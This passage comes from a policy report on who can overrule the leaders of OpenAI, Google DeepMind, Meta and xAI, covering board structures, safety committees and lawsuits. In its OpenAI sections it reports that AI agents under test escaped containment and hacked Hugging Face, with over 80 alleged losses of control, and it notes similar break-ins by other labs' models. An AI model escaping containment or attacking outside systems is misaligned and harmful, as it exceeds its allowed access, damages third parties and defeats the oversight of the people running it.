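In 2023 the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or staff. On 17 November it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors after the dismissal. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned on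 21 November, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Neither the staff nor the investors had any legal right to reinstate Altman. But an AI company is worth little without the people who build its models, and a rich rival was ready to hire them. The board could have refused to take him back and kept its full authority over a company with almost no staff. Altman would probably have gone on building AI elsewhere with the same colleagues and no nonprofit above him.

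An outside review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, though Gioino writes that safety concerns reportedly played some part. If the review was right, the episode did not show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous release. Employees might side with directors who could point to a failed safety test. In 2023 the board in effect asked staff to risk their jobs and shares while giving only a vague public reason.

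Part-time directors learn about a model's dangers mostly from the people they supervise, so a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot trust what the chief executive tells it.

### The restructuring agreements

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure on terms set out in a statement from Delaware and a contract with California. The contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is the best place for an investigator to start and is short enough to read in half an hour.

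The Foundation's power over directors comes from a special class of stock, Class N. As long as the Foundation holds it, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue other stock that carries a vote on directors. Class N is separate from the Foundation's 26% stake, so the Foundation could sell that whole stake and still control the company's board, as *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) points out.

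If the Foundation sold its stake, however, investors could dismiss directors more easily. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also dismiss directors, though only up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes are proportional to ownership and the Foundation votes its 26% against a dismissal, the other shareholders need about 90% of their own shares to reach two-thirds of the total. After a sale, they would need only two-thirds. The Foundation could appoint replacements, but investors could still punish directors who put the mission first.

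OpenAI's certificate of incorporation must require its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, and to ignore stockholders' financial interests. This duty is stricter than the usual one under public benefit corporation law, which requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests. In principle, a director cannot defend an unsafe release by pointing to the revenue.

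A determined executive could get around this duty by denying that a decision is about safety and security, terms that Bracy notes the certificate does not define. The executive could also defend a commercial decision as serving the mission, by claiming that humanity benefits most if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. A court would struggle to disprove that claim. The duty also falls on directors, while employees make most of the daily decisions about testing.

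Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest tax filing left the word "safely" out of its mission, though every earlier filing had included it. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, noticed the change, which has caused some alarm. It probably matters less than it seems, because the memorandum preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, whatever the tax form contains, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the safe development of AGI. Still, the change is odd, since keeping the word would not have hurt OpenAI.

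The most direct check on executives is the Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI set it up in May 2024, shortly after two leaders of its safety work left, and that Altman was at first a member. It is now a committee of the Foundation's board, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Stokel-Walker explains that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can then require further safeguards or halt the release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

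A contract between the company and the Foundation is supposed to give the committee this approval right. The attorney general receives a copy, but the public does not. OpenAI also has not published the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore know that the committee can stop a release, but not what else it can stop.

The attorneys general also obtained rights. OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a serious loss of Class N rights. It must also give notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Bonta's office can meet members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee twice a year and senior people from the company every quarter. The state can hire experts to review the transactions that need notice, and the Foundation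 must reimburse the cost.

None of these rights lets an attorney general veto a proposed change, so one who objects has to persuade OpenAI or go to court. But three weeks is enough time to seek an order before a sale closes, and courts find it far easier to delay a transaction than to undo one.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's authority over the company depends on its directors' willingness to act against the company's board. By October 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on that board, according to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*. The other two were Kolter and Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first five trustees.

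If Kolter and Christiano concluded that Altman had to be dismissed, the decision would normally fall to the company's board, where neither of them has a vote. They could instead ask the Foundation's board to replace the company's directors, which would take six of eleven votes if a simple majority is enough. They would need four more votes from colleagues who had just declined, as company directors, to dismiss Altman, or who would be voting on their own removal.

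The memorandum deals with this conflict by requiring directors who serve on both boards to attend annual training on their duties to each, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Training may help a director who has confused the two roles, but it can't do much about incentives. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation has a financial incentive of its own, since it receives its additional shares only if the company's value grows tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed.

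Several directors also have their own business interests in OpenAI's success. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that is an OpenAI partner. Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the memorandum lets the company's own board decide who qualifies. These business ties don't prove that anyone has voted improperly.

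Christiano's appointment was an improvement, but it came slowly. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board, and it announced Christiano on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and suggests that the motive may have been public relations. OpenAI did choose someone with deep knowledge of how AI systems can escape human control, although another banker would have met the requirement. Taylor said in the Foundation's announcement that Christiano would strengthen the committee's work. Christiano also attends the company's board meetings as an observer, so the committee now has a second expert who can hear what executives tell the directors.

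### Has the committee used its power?

Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for information before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions. He reported no pushback.

Kolter's testimony is better evidence than anything the public has about Anthropic's trust, because he described events he took part in and could have been punished for lying. The testimony also makes it hard to argue that the committee exists only on paper.

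However, outsiders can't tell how much those delays hurt OpenAI, because it has not disclosed which models they affected, how long they lasted or what the committee was worried about. A week's wait for a missing test result would do the company little harm, whereas losing customers to a rival during a month's wait would show that executives accept the committee's decisions even when they hurt. The lack of pushback is just as ambiguous, because executives may not have minded anything the committee asked for.

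A harder test came in July 2026, when AI agents running on models that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

*Not For Private Gain* reconstructs some of the earlier decisions. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed its tests of the models' hacking abilities three days later. These decisions concerned safety and security, the one area in which the nonprofit had kept full authority. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee.

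The incident also exposed a weakness in relying on a power over releases. OpenAI has to bring a model to the committee before releasing it, but a model still in testing can do serious harm without ever reaching that point. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, so it could presumably have demanded stronger containment or a halt to the tests, but only if it had known about the problem. Under the memorandum, Kolter receives whatever safety information the company's board receives, which doesn't help him if staff see no reason to alert the board.

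### OpenAI's response

OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was slowing the growth of some of its most advanced training runs so that its work on safeguards could catch up. It also promised to apply safeguards earlier in training and to more of its internal tests. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a forthcoming model, Astra, as the first to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability, which requires stronger protections. In November OpenAI began letting four outside research groups work on its premises to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

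Slowing a training run sets back a company in a race, so it is better evidence of concern than a statement would be. The size of the setback depends on how long the slowdown lasted, and Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. An indifferent company might also have slowed down for a few weeks while journalists and two attorneys general were watching. OpenAI presented the slowdown as its own choice, so it is evidence about what the executives want, but it doesn't show whether the committee could have forced them to slow down if they had refused.

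### Staff and information

When OpenAI restructured, Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode told Fortune (2025) that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Otherwise, he warned, the commitments might be only words on paper. By September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The Foundation also had no chief executive. The front page of its website lists three grant programmes but no programme for overseeing OpenAI.

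The Foundation may have unannounced oversight staff. The committee can also question OpenAI's safety researchers, who know the models better than any outsider. But those researchers report to the executives whose decisions the committee reviews. A few people who worked only for Kolter could read incident reports every day, notice that one team's odd server crash resembled another team's odd traffic, and tell him before the next meeting.

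Under the memorandum, the company must supply the staff, research and technology that the Foundation reasonably asks for, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the most likely explanation is that the Foundation hasn't asked for them, as one would expect when its board shares nine of its eleven members with the company's board.

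Annual reports were supposed to let the public judge some of this. The memorandum goes further than Delaware law by requiring OpenAI's company to publish a report at least once a year showing progress towards its mission. The restructuring turned one year old on 28 October 2026, and by early December OpenAI did not appear to have published a report. OpenAI could argue that it is not yet late, since the memorandum sets no exact date. There is still no official account of when the committee has intervened or what executives told it about the events before the Hugging Face attack.

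Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to cover exactly these points, and to give figures for the committee's funding and staff that readers could compare from year to year. OpenAI has no obligation to include them, and its board could devote the report to medical breakthroughs instead. Anthropic's first report at least ended with a commentary from its trust, and OpenAI could easily add a similar page signed by Kolter.

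Even the attorney general has had difficulty finding out what happened in the Hugging Face attack. On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over it (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet weighed these claims. But Bonta already had a contractual right to regular meetings and to "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, and he evidently did not think OpenAI had told him enough.

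### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue that boards like OpenAI's are likely to backfire. Their main precedent, which Gioino describes, is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

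For two decades any disputes stayed private. In 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Seven American states withdrew pension money from Unilever, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion in the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

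Fried sees the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Altman. The directors thought they could not trust him to lead a safe company, but Altman ended up still in charge, most of the directors left, and several safety-minded researchers went to work elsewhere. Fried calls this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that the guardians of a mission will hurt investors and damage the mission as well. Fried does not accuse the directors of bad faith.

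Both boards had a clear legal right to act, and both lost to people who controlled something the board could not do without. Unilever owned the ice cream business, and OpenAI's employees could take their skills to Microsoft. Fried's conclusion that the directors made OpenAI less safe is harder to establish, because some of the researchers who left had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities and might have gone anyway.

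Fried prefers an arrangement in which investors can remove the guardians, as he believed Anthropic's investors could. Guardians who know this will push gently and back down before a crisis, which would have saved Unilever a great deal of money. But if the guardians of an AI company back down whenever investors object strongly enough, they cannot stop a release that is both very profitable and very dangerous, which is when the public most needs them. An ice cream boycott mainly hurt Unilever's shareholders, whereas an unsafe model could harm people who own no shares.

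The restructuring did not settle the question that the 2023 dismissal raised. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's current directors are hardly more constrained than the old ones were, but are unlikely to do anything drastic because Altman selected them. That is an exaggeration in at least one case, since D'Angelo was on the board that dismissed Altman. Fried worries more about their successors, who might halt a valuable model and face the same threat of mass resignation, this time from employees who could sell their shares on the stock market. The Safety and Security Committee is better placed than the 2023 board in one respect, because it can delay a single release without removing anyone, which gives staff much less reason to revolt.

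OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps in 2027 or sooner. If investors dislike the agreements, Fried would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to relax them. The memorandum ends only with the written consent of both sides, so OpenAI cannot abandon it alone, but a future attorney general less interested in AI could agree to end it. The Economic Security Project, by contrast, has issued a press release calling on Bonta to revisit the deal and examine whether the Foundation is independent enough to protect its charitable assets.

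## Who can overrule the leaders of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

No trust or nonprofit can overrule the leaders of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Google DeepMind, and SpaceX owns xAI. Meta develops its models itself. One or two founders hold most of the votes in Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, through shares that carry ten votes each. Anyone can look up who holds those votes, but it is much harder to learn who inside each company decides that a model is safe enough to release.

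### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in The Economist's magazine 1843. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis wanted safeguards against the new owner. According to Futurism's summary of the article, one was an ethics board that Hassabis and his original team would control instead of Google. Most of the magazine's sources were anonymous, and outsiders had no published agreement to check their accounts against.

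Such a board might have kept Google from misusing DeepMind's technology, but it would have done little to restrain Hassabis, since he and his colleagues would have controlled it.

DeepMind's leaders then negotiated for years to get more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups among their proposals. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over and that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work (Fudzilla, 2021). The board included Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was about to join it.

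Google could refuse DeepMind more independence because it owned the lab and was covering its large losses. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* cites those losses as a source of tension between them. Hassabis had far more bargaining power before the sale, when he could still have turned Google down.

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a nonprofit-style structure, which is some evidence that they cared about more than money. But founders who simply disliked having a boss would also have asked for autonomy.

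### Who decides on Google's releases

Before its annual meeting, a listed company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which sets out who holds the votes and what the board does. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes, or 52.7% together. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, put their ownership at less than 11% of the company.

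Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet and Google, can overrule Hassabis. The board can dismiss Pichai, and Page and Brin, who together hold a majority of the votes, can replace the whole board at any annual election. Neither founder has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide the vote. Alphabet's founders can therefore restrain each other, whereas a sole controller has no such check.

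Page, Brin and Pichai also form the board's executive committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, notes that this committee did not meet in 2025. The lack of meetings is weak evidence about the founders' influence, because a chief executive who knows that two people can replace the board will probably listen to them without a formal meeting.

Alphabet describes its release process only in general terms. It says that senior management oversees emerging AI issues, and that "various internal committees" that include senior managers and directors oversee how Google handles AI risks. Outsiders cannot tell from this which committee could stop the release of a dangerous model, or whether any has done so. They know more about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

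An investigator should look in Google's safety framework for the name or job title of whoever makes the final decision. If it names only a council, the investigator should also find out who appoints the members and whether the head of the lab can overrule them. If the members report to Hassabis or Pichai, they can give good advice but cannot easily oppose either of them.

### Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta

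Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), he holds 60.8% of the votes. The share counts in the same document imply that he owns about 13.5% of the company.

The other eleven directors are all independent under stock exchange rules, and the board could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive because Meta's executives serve at its discretion. The lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, can call a special meeting and set items on its agenda without Zuckerberg's agreement. But Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace all eleven directors at the next annual meeting, and the new board could reappoint him. He would not need a staff revolt to get his job back, as Sam Altman did at OpenAI.

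One committee of Meta's board oversees whether the company's products, including generative AI, comply with the law. Another weighs the company's growth plans against its risks. The duties Meta lists for them do not include the power to halt a model's release.

Meta's other shareholders can embarrass a director but cannot remove one against Zuckerberg's wishes. *Meta AGM Results* (corpgov) recalculates the votes at the May 2026 annual meeting without Zuckerberg's shares, assuming he followed the board's recommendations. By that count, John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, had the support of only 44.6% of the remaining votes, but he kept his seat.

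### What shareholder proposals reveal

Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote, but these are usually requests, which a board may decline even if they pass. In 2026 the pension plan of the United Church of Canada and other investors asked Alphabet to give its audit committee formal oversight of AI, including risks to human rights. They complained that in October 2025 Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties. The board replied that all the directors already oversaw AI, and that broadly written duties let the committees adapt as new risks arose.

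The proposal won 3.73% of the vote. Alphabet does not publish results by class of share, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates how investors outside Class B, the ten-vote shares held almost entirely by insiders, voted. Shareholders cast about 12,370 million votes on the proposal, of which 461 million were in favour. If all 8,358 million Class B votes went against it, the support among the rest was

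461 ÷ (12,370 − 8,358) ≈ 11.5%.

The analysis calls this method conservative, but for a shareholder proposal it gives the highest possible figure for outside support. If some Class B holders backed the proposal or did not vote, support among the other investors was lower than 11.5%. Most outside investors did not support the proposal, so the founders did not defeat a popular demand for more oversight of AI.

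The table compares this result with others from the two companies' 2026 meetings. The Meta estimates remove only Zuckerberg's votes and leave out abstentions.

| Proposal | Support as counted | Estimated support without insiders' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: report on the use of data for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
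| Meta: report on the use of data for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Meta: publish vote results by class of share | 20.1% | 64.7% |

Outside investors overwhelmingly want votes in proportion to their money, but far fewer want their companies to do more about AI. Ending the founders' control would therefore make these leaders easier to remove, but it might not make them more cautious. None of the AI proposals in the table was specifically about catastrophic risks, so investors' views on those risks are harder to judge.

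The last proposal in the table would have made this arithmetic unnecessary. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged fellow shareholders to support it, and most of those other than Zuckerberg apparently did, but it failed. Outsiders can still estimate the split within days of a meeting, because Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives exact totals for every vote and the proxy statement gives Zuckerberg's exact holdings.

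A proposal can be useful even when it fails, because the board explains in writing why it opposes it. Alphabet's directors have stated that the full board is ultimately responsible for AI risk, which will make it harder for them to deny responsibility for a serious failure. Outsiders also need to check the replies. In response to a proposal on misinformation, Alphabet wrote that it published its AI Principles in 2018 and that "they continue to guide" its work, although Google has since dropped their pledge on weapons.

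The oversight proposal seems unlikely to have influenced Alphabet before the vote, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that it did, citing the Risk and Compliance Committee that the company created in October 2025. The proposal criticises changes that Alphabet made in the same month, so the investors must have finished writing it after those changes. The new committee also met only once in 2025.

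### How xAI gave up its public purpose

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report.

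By 9 May 2024, xAI had removed the public benefit language from its charter without announcing it, according to Sacra's *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status*. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its nonprofit mission. A year later, his lawyer in that case, Marc Toberoff, still described xAI as a public benefit corporation in a court filing, according to an article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The article also reports that xAI never published any of the required updates on its public benefit.

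The public learned of the change in 2025, when CNBC reported it (MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*). A small nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had obtained xAI's corporate records from the state. The nonprofit's executives accused xAI of using the label for branding and then dropping it without explanation, according to another article on MEXC.

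xAI's silence about dropping its PBC status is worse evidence about its leaders than the change itself, because customers and recruits went on believing in a commitment that no longer existed. A sincere founder might have decided that the status added paperwork and did little good, since its legal duties are weak, but could easily have said so publicly. Anyone relying on a company's PBC status should check the state's records at least once a year, and sooner if a benefit report is missing.

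### Musk's votes after the SpaceX listing

xAI later merged with Musk's social network X, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then acquired the combined business. SpaceX filed to list its shares on 20 May 2026. investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026) reports that Musk held 12.3% of the one-vote shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote shares. A month earlier, The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) had given Musk about 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity.

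The 85.1% figure dates from before the listing. Selling new one-vote shares would have reduced it by less than one percentage point if SpaceX raised the $75 billion it was seeking at its target valuation of $1.75 trillion. On either estimate, Musk can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Like Anthropic, SpaceX qualifies for Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies.

The listing gave outsiders more information about xAI, but less power over it than they might have hoped. While xAI was private, it did not have to publish its accounts. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), the prospectus shows that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Musk therefore profits from the growth of a lab that competes with his own, which is relevant when he comments on either. The combined accounts are less useful for judging xAI itself, because they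 mix a lab and a social network with a rocket business.

### Is a single controller easier to judge?

There is a reasonable case for preferring one controller to the layers of oversight at Anthropic and OpenAI. If Meta releases a dangerous model, nobody will have to work out how a trust, a nominating committee and seven directors interacted. Zuckerberg has the votes to replace a board that wants the release, and he cannot say that investors made him do it. Meta's directors defend his extra votes by saying they let the company focus on the long term. By that reasoning, he can delay a profitable product for safety. If he never does, outsiders learn more about his priorities than they would if shareholders could dismiss him, though he could still cite competition from other labs as his reason.

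Outsiders can only judge the decisions they hear about. Separate boards and committees include people who know what happened and do not depend entirely on the chief executive. The public learned that OpenAI's directors doubted Altman's candour because the directors had the power to dismiss him and used it. Kolter could testify about delayed models because he led a committee that had asked for the delays. At Meta and xAI, the people best placed to describe a disputed release work for the person who approved it.

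The word "accountable" is also ambiguous when applied to a sole controller. Everyone knows whom to blame, but nobody inside the company can impose consequences. For example, the investors who opposed Elkann's re-election knew who had kept him on the board but could do nothing about it.

### Can a controller reverse any promise alone?

Founders who hold most of the votes can usually reverse a voluntary promise, and a company can do so quietly, as xAI did when it dropped its status as a public benefit corporation. Musk and Zuckerberg come closer to holding this power alone than Anthropic's seven founders do, or than Page and Brin, who need each other's votes for a majority.

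A controlling shareholder has less freedom to break a promise that someone outside the company can enforce. Other shareholders can sue, and Meta's proxy statement includes an investor's account of a $190 million settlement over claims that directors had failed to oversee Zuckerberg and another executive on privacy. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, can also enforce a settlement with Meta known as a consent order. The order sets independence requirements for the directors who oversee privacy, and an outside assessor reviews Meta's privacy practices every two years. Zuckerberg cannot cancel those arrangements by voting his shares. For each safety promise a founder-controlled lab makes, an investigator should find out whether its leaders would need the agreement of anyone outside the company to drop it.

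## What courts and regulators can enforce or bring to light

Leaders cannot safely drop a promise if somebody outside the company can take them to court over it. Whether an outsider can sue depends more on the legal form of the promise than on how firmly the leaders made it. A statement about safety testing may have little legal effect in a podcast, but it can lead to a state lawsuit if customers rely on it, and to a claim for damages if it appears in a share prospectus.

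| Basis of the promise | Who can enforce it | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| A PBC's public purpose | Stockholders with a large enough holding | Mainly a court order to the board |
| A charity's purpose | The state attorney general, and occasionally a donor | Orders about the charity's assets and leaders |
| Statements to the public | State attorneys general; in California, also private plaintiffs who lost money or property | Penalties for the state; an order to stop |
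| Statements to investors | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Damages and fines, sometimes from leaders personally |
| A published safety framework | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU rules on general-purpose AI models | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

### Suing over a public benefit purpose

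The people a public benefit corporation is meant to benefit cannot enforce its purpose, because under the Delaware Code its directors owe them no duty merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model could still sue over the injury, as they could sue any company.

The restriction is practical because Anthropic means to benefit humanity, and if every beneficiary could sue, anyone alive could challenge any decision. Delaware instead leaves enforcement to stockholders who together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, stockholders can also sue if they together own shares worth at least $2 million, which is the lower threshold for any company worth more than $100 million.

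Going public therefore makes a large difference. Anthropic's gift of 846.8 million shares to its public benefit fund was about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all. Under the 2% rule a plaintiff needs about 340 million of them, so even a co-founder with 240 million could not sue alone. Now take $1 trillion as a round figure for the value of a listed Anthropic. Each share would be worth

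$1,000 billion ÷ 17 billion ≈ $59,

and a plaintiff would need

$2,000,000 ÷ $59 ≈ 34,000 shares,

or about 0.0002% of the company. Under the 2% rule the necessary stake would be worth $20 billion. At any other share price, dividing $2 million by the price gives the number of shares. Plaintiffs can pool their holdings, so 200 people with $10,000 each would qualify.

Winning a suit would be much harder than qualifying to bring one, because judges defer to informed and disinterested directors. A board whose minutes record an hour's discussion of a model's dangers could probably defend releasing the model. Stockholders who think the company is too cautious can use the same provision, since their financial interests are among those the directors must balance. A suit may be most useful for the information it uncovers. Delaware lets stockholders with a proper purpose inspect certain board records,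 which could show whether directors discussed a danger at all.

### Attorneys general and charities

State attorneys general could demand terms from OpenAI because they enforce the purposes of charities, and OpenAI is the only one of the five labs controlled by a charity. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office investigated for a year and a half before it let the restructuring go ahead, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Bonta had no similar power over Anthropic, Google or Meta, which were never charities.

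OpenAI's nonprofit origins are a stronger commitment than they may have seemed in 2015, because the founders put assets under a rule that they could not later cancel without facing an attorney general. But an attorney general has other work, a limited budget and elections to win. If the attorney general decides not to act, the people a charity is supposed to benefit usually can't act instead.

### Misleading the public

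California Attorney General Rob Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face uses laws that apply to any business. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state ask a court to end conduct that endangers the community. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but left out or removed safeguards during those tests and broke its own internal policies. If the court agrees, routine assurances about safety will carry a legal risk that they did not obviously carry before.

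OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He has a point about fairness, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organisations' systems, but his reply doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own tests.

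The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. The total would depend on what counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would come to $200,000 for each defendant, a trivial amount for OpenAI, but a million misled customers would come to $2.5 billion. An order to stop testing dangerous models without better containment could hurt OpenAI more than either penalty, because it would slow the company down.

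Private groups have also sued under this law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, asks a California court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The groups rely heavily on the leaders' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Using such remarks in court gives leaders a reason to stop making them. If they did, outsiders would know less about what leaders believe.

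Most of these cases name only companies, but Florida's June 2026 suit also names Sam Altman. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. A chief executive who is sued personally has more to fear than one whose company will pay the penalty.

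### Statements to investors

A lab that sells shares to the public has to be more careful about what it tells investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over an important falsehood or omission in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors and the executives who signed it, unless those people can show that they took reasonable care. To sue over later statements, including interviews and social media posts, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

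Leaders can be sued personally in these cases. Elon Musk lost a trial in which Twitter shareholders accused him of defrauding them, and he has asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the case (Law360's *Musk Wants 9th Circ. To Weigh Twitter Investor Trial Loss*).

A lab might state in its prospectus that it had tested every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, when it had skipped one. If the share price fell when the truth came out, investors could sue for their losses. A statement that the lab "takes safety seriously" would rarely support a claim, because courts hold that no reasonable investor relies on vague self-praise.

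Securities law also protects investors, not the public. If a lab broke a safety promise, released a dangerous model and became more valuable as a result, its shareholders would have no loss to recover. And companies can reduce their legal exposure by listing everything that might go wrong. As Irreplaceable Education Fund points out in its complaint, Anthropic warned in its amended registration statement of 10 November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. This warning reveals little about the intentions of Anthropic's leaders, because an indifferent company with good lawyers would have included it too.

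Specific claims about what a company has already done are more informative, because the company can be held liable if they are false. An investigator can compare a lab's website with its prospectus line by line. If the lab promises outside testing of every model on its website but mentions testing only "where appropriate" in its prospectus, its lawyers may have doubted the stronger claim.

### How SB 53 makes a safety framework enforceable

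SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, turns some voluntary safety promises into legal duties. Its main provisions apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

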